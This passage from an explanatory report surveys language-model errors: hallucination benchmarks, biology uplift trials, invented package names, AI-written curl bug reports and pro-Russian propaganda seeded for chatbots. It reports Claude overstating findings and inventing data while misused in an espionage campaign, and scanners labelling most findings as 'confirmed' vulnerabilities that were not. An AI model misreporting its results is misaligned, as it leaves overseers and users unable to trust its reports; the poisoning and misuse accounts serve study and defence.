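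Reasoning is least useful when a model should decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) collects questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, including some whose answer has changed since the model's training data ended, and concludes that reasoning models fail on them. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that post-training for reasoning made models less likely to abstain. Developers have since reduced hallucination rates a good deal, so newer reasoning models may do better.

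### What search adds

Web search has a much larger effect than extra reasoning. On HalluHard, search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to 30%, and that of GPT-5.2 Thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. Both models are now old, but the comparison is useful because each was tested on the same questions with and without search.

Search reduced some kinds of error more than others. Fan and colleagues checked whether each source that a model cited existed, and then whether it supported the claim. For Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions, search reduced the rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate of claims that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, the typical error changed from citing an invented paper to citing a real one that didn't say what the model claimed, which is harder to notice because the link works.

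A test of Google's AI Overviews, the answers that appear above its search results, found something similar. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the startup Oumi entered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google for the *New York Times*. Overviews were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% after Google switched to Gemini 3. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of only 55.1 on the same questions. The systems and measures differ, but search probably explains most of a gap that large.

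However, the links became less useful for checking the answers. With Gemini 2, the linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers, and with Gemini 3 they failed to support 56%. The share of all answers that were both right and supported therefore fell:

Gemini 2: 85% × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 54%

Gemini 3: 91% × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 40%

An unsupported answer can still be right, perhaps because the model had the fact in its weights, but a user who follows the link can't confirm it there. Oumi used its own AI model to check the results, which adds some error. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for.

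The system sometimes found the right page and still gave the wrong answer. For example, it found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, and then claimed there was no record of his induction.

Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand an acronym or technical term before it can search for it efficiently. This could limit how much a search tool helps a model whose training data was filtered.

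### Scores in hazardous fields

Developers can't publish a benchmark of the most dangerous facts, because the answer key would itself be hazardous. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) supplied the harmless biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* and also covers chemistry and computer security. The Virology Capabilities Test is narrower and focuses on the practical knowledge virologists use in the laboratory. Reflection AI evaluated Beam on 279 of the test's questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. A text-only model can attempt only the other 107, so its score isn't comparable with that of a model that can see the images.

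When Götting and colleagues introduced the virology test in 2025, virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, scored about 44%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the best current scores are probably well above 44%. The 2025 results suggest that models had more of this specialized knowledge available than a typical expert did, even though it is scarce on the web.

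Scores on WMDP are harder to interpret, because a program that always picks the longest option gets 46% on the biology questions. The usual correction for guessing assumes random picks, which would score 25%, and for this program it gives

(46 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 28%

With the correction, a program that knows no biology would appear to have reliable knowledge of more than a quarter of the questions. The right options are probably longer because question writers add qualifications to make them strictly correct. A model that scores 60% appears to know 47% of the material if the baseline is 25%, but only 26% if the baseline is 46%. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much the model relied on length. The fill-in version of the test avoids this problem.

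Refusals can make scores too low if a tester marks them as errors. A developer should therefore test an open-weight model with its refusals removed to find out what an attacker could get from it, and with them left in to find out what an ordinary user could get.

A high score on either test is good evidence that a model has specialized knowledge, and a reason to test it further. It is much weaker evidence that somebody could use the model to complete a hazardous task. As Reflection AI acknowledges, the virology test measures knowledge, not the whole process of misuse. Someone attempting such a task would also have to ask the right questions, obtain materials, handle equipment and notice when a step had failed.

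Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose that servicing a P7 takes ten settings and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9^10). A user could do better than that, because a mechanic might spot a bad setting, look it up or try again. An expert is more likely to catch the errors than a novice, so the same model could help the two by very different amounts, and a benchmark score can't measure that difference.

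### Rarity, guessing and bad sources

The best-supported explanation for why a model lacks certain facts is that they are rare in its training data. This fits the document counts from 2022 and the weaker recall of rare facts in 2025. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger open-weight models, which have more room for rare facts, were more accurate. The singleton bound likewise predicts errors on facts that training data seldom mentions.

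Models that know similar amounts can make very different numbers of mistakes, which rarity can't explain. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and about 49% incorrectly, while Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and about 31% incorrectly. Their developers presumably trained them on much the same public web, so the difference more likely comes from post-training, which affects whether a model answers or abstains when it is unsure.

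Jackson and colleagues' results on model size support this division. Accuracy rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. On HalluHard the rate did fall, from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, probably because the two benchmarks measure different things. HalluHard's rate covers errors in everything the model claims, so a model that knows more will do better even if it guesses just as readily. Artificial Analysis's rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get right, which separates guessing from knowledge.

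The wide range of hallucination rates shows that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing. It doesn't prove Kalai and colleagues' claim that benchmarks which reward guessing caused the problem. Developers may also want an assistant that answers readily because users dislike being told "I don't know".

Conflicting sources seem to matter less, at least on these tests. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions while resolving conflicts between sources, and corrected some of the remaining answers. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 56.5, and accepting a reasonable range for numerical answers raised it to 58.4. Faulty or overly strict answer keys therefore accounted for about four points, and more than 40 points of the shortfall remained. Conflicts can still mislead a system that searches. Google's Overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing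 on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed.

Benchmark scores probably understate how much of a problem outdated sources are in everyday use, because benchmark developers deliberately avoid the problem. *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, and fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions were about information first published in 2025. People often ask about things that do change, such as prices, laws and software versions. For these questions, frequent mention of an outdated answer can make a model less accurate. If Tarnbeck lowered the P7's valve setting after ten years, hundreds of old pages might still give 6.2 bar and only one would give the new figure. A model without search would probably repeat the old figure confidently.

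## Trials of people using models on hazardous tasks

Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether a model helps people finish a task even though some of its answers are wrong. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with other resources, such as a search engine. The largest published trials on hazardous subjects are in biology, and they use harmless materials or computer exercises in place of dangerous work.

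### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models. The 77 in the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

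Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. There were 39 sessions of four hours each. Everyone received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no laboratory instructions. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

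The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%).

Some of the other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks, more people in the model group than in the internet group reached the step. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the results a positive trend.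 But the steps aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones.

### What the intervals leave open

The ratio of 5.2% to 6.6% is 0.79, which would mean that models made people about a fifth less likely to finish. This ratio is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. Two more successes in the model group would have raised it to about 1.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if the internet group's true rate were exactly 6.6%, the true rate with models could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

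The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, a ratio of 2.1. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%, a ratio of about 2.3. Both ratios lie inside the interval, so the result is compatible with them. The trial does contradict the forecasts that a quarter or more of the people with models would finish. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

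To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. They estimated that a participant with language models was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the earlier interval by coincidence.) Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in this range.

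The range includes both 1 and 2, so the models may have made no difference or may have doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that the models made no difference or lowered the success rate. Given the range, a tripling is unlikely and a fivefold increase very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

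These limits apply to the average novice. One or two people could have used the models exceptionally well without noticeably changing an average over 77 people, and misuse would take only a few people. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But in other ways the trial was easier than real misuse, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

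### Larger gains at a computer

Earlier trials mostly tested planning on paper. RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published one in 2024. RAND's was a red-team study, in which people play the part of attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports limited evidence from early controlled studies that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet. The few hands-on laboratory studies before Hong and colleagues' trial had ten participants or fewer, or were short.

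More recent trials on computer-based tasks have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or wrote programs for biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between using models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked in only one condition. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers against existing answer keys. Overall accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models.

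They report this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. Accuracy rose to about three and a half times its original level, which is still a large increase.

| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with models |
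|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of the programming tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

For the task in the last row, the researchers gave both groups the scientific paper it was based on, and the group with a model had no advantage. Much of the uplift on the other tasks may therefore have come from finding the right information, which a model does faster than a novice with a search engine. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

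On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, including a virology test on which experts scored 22%, novices with models scored higher than experts who had only the internet. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time, so some of the difference may be due to effort.

A model might help more at a computer than in a laboratory for several reasons. A test question already contains the right technical terms and relevant details, while a novice at a bench has to work out what to ask. A person can also copy a model's written answer without understanding it, but keeping cells free of contamination takes skill that can't be copied. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show the hand movements. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026)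 points out that routine laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from published figures may leave out.

The studies also used different measures. Zhang and colleagues counted each correct answer, while Hong and colleagues' main measure required success at three difficult tasks, so partial help barely affected it. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants also had experience testing language models and may have used them better than a typical novice would.

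### What people did with wrong answers

Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended wrong DNA sequences and materials, so lack of manual skill doesn't fully explain the laboratory result. Participants with models placed their first orders for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' orders were correct about equally often.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published a closer look at the DNA-assembly task, using the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Sixty people in the model group had ordered materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these orders as correct. But many people had ordered several DNA fragments, only some of which were right. The notebooks show which ones they actually used in their last attempt:

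| Model group, last attempt at assembling DNA | People |
|---|---|
| Ordered any materials | 60 |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 |
| Used the right fragments but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right fragments and method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of these 60 people, 31 were still working from a plan that couldn't succeed when they gave up or ran out of time. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. Hands-on work was therefore an obstacle, but a smaller one than it appeared from the original count, in which 12 of 56 succeeded. The table covers only the model group, and people who rely on websites also choose wrong materials, so it doesn't show how many of these flawed plans the models caused.

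How much time people lost to wrong answers is harder to establish. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, lists searching hundreds of pages for the wrong advice among the problems that future trials must solve. Participants seem to have noticed the models' limits in a general way. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had models came to think that the models helped less, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

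In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83.1% of the people with models tried to verify the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models. Even so, when they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, novices with models scored 42.2%, while the best model alone scored 60.5%, so they also seem to have rejected or failed to obtain many correct answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

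People who deferred to the models tended to score higher on tasks at a computer, but in the laboratory many people followed plans that couldn't work. Novices can't easily tell which situation they are in. Experts presumably can, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this explains why models have helped trained researchers more. Neither trial tested this explanation, because the only experts in them worked without models. Righetti argues that trials with experts are essential. Such trials would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

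### Newer models and the developers' judgements

The laboratory trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. Developers released four leading models while it was running, according to Righetti, and many more have followed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in the transcripts, and handle badly written questions much better. The researchers expect that a new trial could show more uplift. The completed trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model.

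Newer models still make errors of judgement in laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records of 20 real projects from drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory had decided. A laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one, so this score may somewhat understate the models' judgement. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it.

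Developers have to decide on safeguards without waiting for a large trial. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 partly because of its own trials, which Zhang and colleagues describe as showing notable uplift in acquiring such weapons. They also note that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, in some cases only eight to ten.

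Anthropic judged in its June and September 2026 system cards, which report its safety tests, that its models could help with known types of chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. This distinction is plausible because known types have a scientific literature that a model can learn from, while a novel one would require conclusions not found in any document. But Anthropic was judging its own products, and its judgement could change with the next model.

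These judgements don't contradict Hong and colleagues' result. The trial found no significant effect, but an interval as wide as 0.74 to 2.62 is also compatible with the position of companies that added safeguards because they couldn't show that models don't help.

### Whether errors protect

The laboratory results give some support to the idea that a model's unreliability is itself a safeguard. Hazardous work takes many steps, a novice often can't recognize a wrong answer, and one wrong choice early can waste weeks. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that a misleading answer may deter people better than a refusal. It can keep a determined person busy on something that will never work,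 when a refusal would have prompted them to look elsewhere.

This protection depends on the user not finding the errors. In the earlier example of ten pump settings, a model that was 90% reliable on each had a 35% chance of getting them all right. If the mechanic can tell when a setting is wrong and try once more, with the same chance of success, the chance of getting all ten right rises to about 90%. With three tries per setting, it is 99%.

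How quickly repeated attempts remove errors depends on the feedback. *ABC-Bench* (2026) had a model write programs for a laboratory robot. The programs contained errors, but the model consistently corrected them after seeing the error message once, and all three of the resulting experiments worked. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could also try as often as they liked, but many still ended with the wrong plan. A failed experiment doesn't produce a message identifying the wrong step, and asking the same model again may not help if it makes the same mistake each time. Repeated attempts therefore remove errors much more slowly at the bench than in work that a computer can check.

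An expert can notice a model's mistake without an error message. Someone who knows the field could supply one-sentence hints like those in Reilly and colleagues' study, but a novice probably couldn't. If so, a model's errors protect least against the people who are already closest to being able to do harm.

A better model that gave everyone correct advice could plausibly have raised the success rate on this task considerably, without improving anyone's manual skill. If all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate as those with a workable plan, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more skilled. It also covers only this task, and later tasks stopped many of those who completed it.

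Errors can also cause harm. A person with no bad intent may cause an accident by following wrong advice while handling something dangerous. A model that deliberately misled people about hazardous biology would mislead vaccine researchers too, and a user with access to several models could compare their answers. A company that relied on errors to prevent misuse would be relying on a fault that it and its competitors are trying to fix, because their customers want correct answers.

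## Security work: recorded errors and ways of catching them

Model errors are better documented in computer security than in biology, because people already use models for security work every day and computers can check many of the answers. Registries list the software packages that exist, open-source projects publish their verdicts on bug reports, and AI companies sometimes describe attacks carried out with their products. In these records, models have found real flaws in heavily tested code, but they have also named software that doesn't exist and exaggerated their findings.

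### Software that doesn't exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that others publish on registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models that write code also recommend packages, some of which don't exist. Neither registry reviews a newcomer's uploads, so an attacker could publish malicious code under one of these invented names and wait for someone to install it on a model's advice.

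In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues published in 2025. Spracklen's team had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of commercial models' package references and 21.7% of open models' were to packages that didn't exist. The team counted 205,474 different invented package names.

Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. The lowest rate was about the same as the lowest from 2024, though the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer did worse than the commercial ones. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, and if so, their rates would be higher on fresh questions. But the models answered without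 searching, and a coding assistant that can look up packages in a registry should do better.

Churilov found 2,282 different package names that models had invented. Most came from only one of the five models, but 104 came from all five. These 104 were less than 5% of the invented names but accounted for 42% of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363). One explanation he suggests is that web tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, and every company's model learns it. This would fit the finding in *HALoGEN* that many invented package names do occur in pretraining data.

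Attackers seem to have made little use of these names so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or roughly 1%, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

A user can also prompt the error by mentioning a package that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes one such request, to which 16 of 17 models responded as if the package were real. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a worked example and a security tip for it. Another model attributed a different nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives a programmer less reason to look it up. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often models accept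 a false premise.

### False alarms at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. For years the project paid for reports of security flaws, and in 2025 people began to send in large numbers of false ones that language models had written. According to LWN, the project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He also tried bans, which people could evade with a new account, and public shaming, which helped only somewhat. The project closed its reward programme on 1 February 2026.

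Two months later the false reports had stopped being a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that nearly every report now involves AI and that the project confirms 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, the same as in 2024 or slightly more. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Models had improved, but the project had also removed the financial incentive for careless reports, and it's impossible to tell from its figures which mattered more.

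Two scans with Anthropic's models give a closer view of the remaining errors. In May 2026 curl received an analysis by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first given to only a few organizations because of its skill at finding security flaws. In November the project received results from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks important open-source software. Curl's maintainers reviewed every claimed vulnerability:

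| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities claimed | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or wrong | 3 | 4 |

OSS Scanner correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 reports (91%), but only 5 of the 45 (11%) described vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the reports were of high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Many described situations that no user had ever run into. One had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

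The 11% isn't clearly worse than the 15 to 16% from the spring. With only 45 reports, the true rate could be from about 5% to 24%, and the project had meanwhile raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

On 15 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher using the same service, OSS Scanner, reported a curl flaw that Stenberg ranks among the worst in a long time. According to *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts published with it, the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release schedule by two weeks. In April Stenberg had expected close to 50 confirmed vulnerabilities for the whole year, and by November the project had 81. A maintainer who had dismissed AI reports because of the bad ones in 2025 would have missed many of these vulnerabilities.

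### An attack with invented results

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation against roughly 30 organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

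Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported obtaining login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic gives no error rate, and it was describing the misuse of its own product. Outside experts quoted by Live Science doubted that the attack was as autonomous as the company suggested, but one listed the need to correct hallucinated findings among the details that "ring true". The operation is also more than a year old, so it shows a kind of error to look for but not how often current models make it.

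The attackers could find out that the login details were false by trying them once. Somebody could recognize the supposedly critical discovery as public information only by already knowing that it was public or by spending time finding out.

### Propaganda planted for chatbots

People can also cause errors by publishing false claims where models will find them. The Pravda network is a collection of websites and social media accounts that republish pro-Russian propaganda. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* argues that one potential aim is to get chatbots to repeat this propaganda, a practice it calls "LLM grooming".

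Estimates of the effect on chatbots differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Who measured it | What they counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation | False narratives from the Pravda network repeated as answers | 33% |
| Four disinformation researchers | False claims | 5% |
| The same four researchers | References to Pravda websites | 8% |
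| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank | Links to Russian state sources in answers about Ukraine | Almost 20% |

NewsGuard treats its result as proof that the network can spread disinformation through chatbots. The four researchers called that figure overblown. Pulse-Z quotes them as saying that most answers that referred to a Pravda site did so to debunk it, and that the references were concentrated on subjects mainstream outlets had barely covered. The think tank's figure of almost 20%, reported by Desmarais (2025) in *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*, counts links, not false answers, and an answer can link to a state source without endorsing it.

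The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33% and 5%. A tester who asks about false stories the network has promoted will find more repetition than one who asks about the war in general. An ordinary user cannot tell from either figure how often a chatbot will repeat propaganda on another subject.

The four researchers' explanation also fits the expectation that obscure facts are the easiest to falsify. Seeding should therefore work best on small local stories and on new claims that journalists haven't yet checked.

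The problem persists. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in July that Google's Gemini and other chatbots had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including for a claim that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

When a chatbot's answer links to a web page, the chatbot usually found the page through search, and a company can prevent this by blocking the site. The experiments with planted documents suggest that a model can also learn a false claim in training, in which case blocking doesn't help. To find the source of a false answer, an investigator can ask the same question with search turned off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from search.

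### Why some errors matter less

Language models can invent login details, yet some have completed simulated attacks on a computer network that require many correct steps in a row. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 a model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version finished in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement well. The true success rate could be from about 11% to 60% for the earlier version and from 31% to 83% for the newer one. Even if the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The successes still need explaining, because each required completing 32 consecutive steps.

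If a model had one try at each step and every step were equally hard, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of 96% per step, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98%. But a model working on a computer can usually try again, which helps here as it did with the ten pump settings. Suppose that it gets a step right 80% of the time and always notices when it has failed:

| Tries allowed per step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
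|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 96% | 27% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 77% |

A fairly error-prone model can therefore finish a long task if it gets immediate feedback on each error. The table isn't an estimate of the tested models' real error rates, since some steps are harder than others and a model may repeat the same mistake. Failed attempts can also alert a real network's defenders.

Code and login attempts give this kind of feedback. A program runs or crashes, and a password is accepted or rejected. A false intelligence claim, such as that a stolen file reveals a company's plans, produces no error message. A failed laboratory experiment, as in the novice trial, seldom shows which step was wrong.

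In the curl scans, running a program could check some claims but not others. Anthropic's reports came with reproducers, small programs that trigger the reported behaviour, and 91% of the reports described something that needed fixing. But most of the reports were wrong about whether the behaviour endangers anyone. Running a program can't settle that, because it depends on how people use curl and what its documentation promises.

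A high score on a task with immediate feedback is weak evidence that a model will be reliable on a task without it. An error rate measured on single, unchecked answers can also understate how dangerous a model is when it can run its own code.

### Ways of catching errors

The simplest check is to ask the same question again. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that did this, and it reduced correct answers as well as errors. Repeating the question catches most random guesses but often misses errors that the model has learned. If a model knows nothing about the Tarnbeck P7, the fictional pump, and picks at random from 20 plausible valve settings, two answers will disagree 95% of the time. But if it read the wrong setting, "4 bar", in a forum post and gives that answer 90% of the time, both answers will be 4 bar 81% of the time.

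Checking with a different model helps if the two make different mistakes. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct invented package names came from only one of their models, so a second model would often not produce the same invented name. But Churilov's 104 shared names account for 42% of the invented mentions, and agreement between models could make those names look more trustworthy. The five models learned from much the same web text, so their answers aren't independent.

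A model's own statement of confidence is weaker still. The Mythos report called all five of its findings "confirmed", and *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) quotes its account of the model rechecking each candidate against the source code before recording it. The maintainers accepted one of the five. Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, so rechecking the code alone may not have been enough to rule them out. The recheck could still have removed many worse candidates, since the report lists only those that survived. The same analysis listed about twenty ordinary bugs with, in Stenberg's words, "barely any false positives".

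*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of several methods on eight models that wrote Python code. Looking things up did best. The right-hand column gives the number of packages the models named, compared with ordinary sampling.

| Method | Share of packages that were invented | Packages named |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 24.7% | 100% |
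| Greedy decoding | 19.3% | 60% |
| The model revises its own answer | 19.0% | 49% |
| DoLa, a method that changes how the model scores tokens | 32.3% | 64% |
| Retrieved information in the prompt | 11.5% | 75% |

Combining the two columns gives a rough estimate of how many invented and real packages each method eliminated. With retrieval, the models named about 65% fewer invented packages and 12% fewer real ones. When they revised their own answers, they named about 62% fewer invented packages but also 47% fewer real ones. Self-revision therefore lost many more useful suggestions, although some of the missing real packages may have been unnecessary. The models in this test included very small ones, which explains why nearly a quarter of their packages were invented. The improvement for a leading model could be quite different.

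A programmer can go further and check every name against the registry. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to prevent invented names altogether by building this check into the writing process. The check raises false alarms when the list is incomplete. In the test of eight models, a checker that didn't know which modules come built into Python would have put the ordinary invention rate at 32.3% instead of 24.7%, and nearly a quarter of its alarms would have been false. Churilov's earlier versions also used an old list and counted some correct import statements as invented packages. When he rechecked the names against the live registries, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

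Finding a package in a registry shows that it exists, but not that it is safe or does what the model said. Once an attacker registers an invented name, the lookup succeeds. The 25 names registered after Churilov's test, including the one with malware, would have failed the check before registration and passed it afterwards. A cautious programmer would also look at who published the package, how old it is and how many people use it. Checking that a link works has the same limit, since links in Google's AI Overviews often worked but didn't support the answer.

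Human review caught the errors that mattered at curl, but it was slow. Stenberg's team spent hours on the five Mythos findings and several days on the 45 from OSS Scanner, and eleven bugs from the second batch were still unfixed when he wrote about them. In October 2026 the project began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public, because its maintainers could no longer keep up and hoped others would help. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. He also asks people who report bugs to include a reproducer and explain the problem in a few sentences of their own, since anyone who can't do so probably doesn't understand it.

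Reviewers can also trust a model too much, as the overconfident novices did in Zhang and colleagues' biology study, and time pressure makes this worse. In one example from Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. That is enough time to look for obvious nonsense but not to repeat the work.

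None of the curl figures shows how many flaws the models missed. The maintainers can count false alarms, but nobody has a complete list of curl's flaws, so nobody knows what share a scan found. While Stenberg was drafting his post about Mythos, security researchers sent in more suspected problems.

### One real report in a hundred

How useful a check is depends heavily on how common real cases are. Suppose that a project receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 describe a real vulnerability. A checker passes 90% of the real reports and wrongly passes 5% of the others:

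real reports passed = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false reports passed = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

share of passed reports that are real = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

The checker judges 95% of the 10,000 reports correctly, but 85% of the 585 it passes are false because far more of the reports were false than real. It also rejects ten real vulnerabilities. It is still useful because it shortens the review. At an hour per report, one person could review the 585 in about 15 weeks but would need about five years to review all 10,000.

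If 1,500 of the 10,000 reports were real, close to curl's rate in the spring of 2026, the same checker would pass 1,350 real reports and 425 false ones, so about 76% of the passed reports would be real. A company that tested the checker on equal numbers of real and false reports would find that about 95% of the passed reports were real. Each figure is correct for its mix of reports, but a reviewer needs one from a realistic mix to know what to expect.

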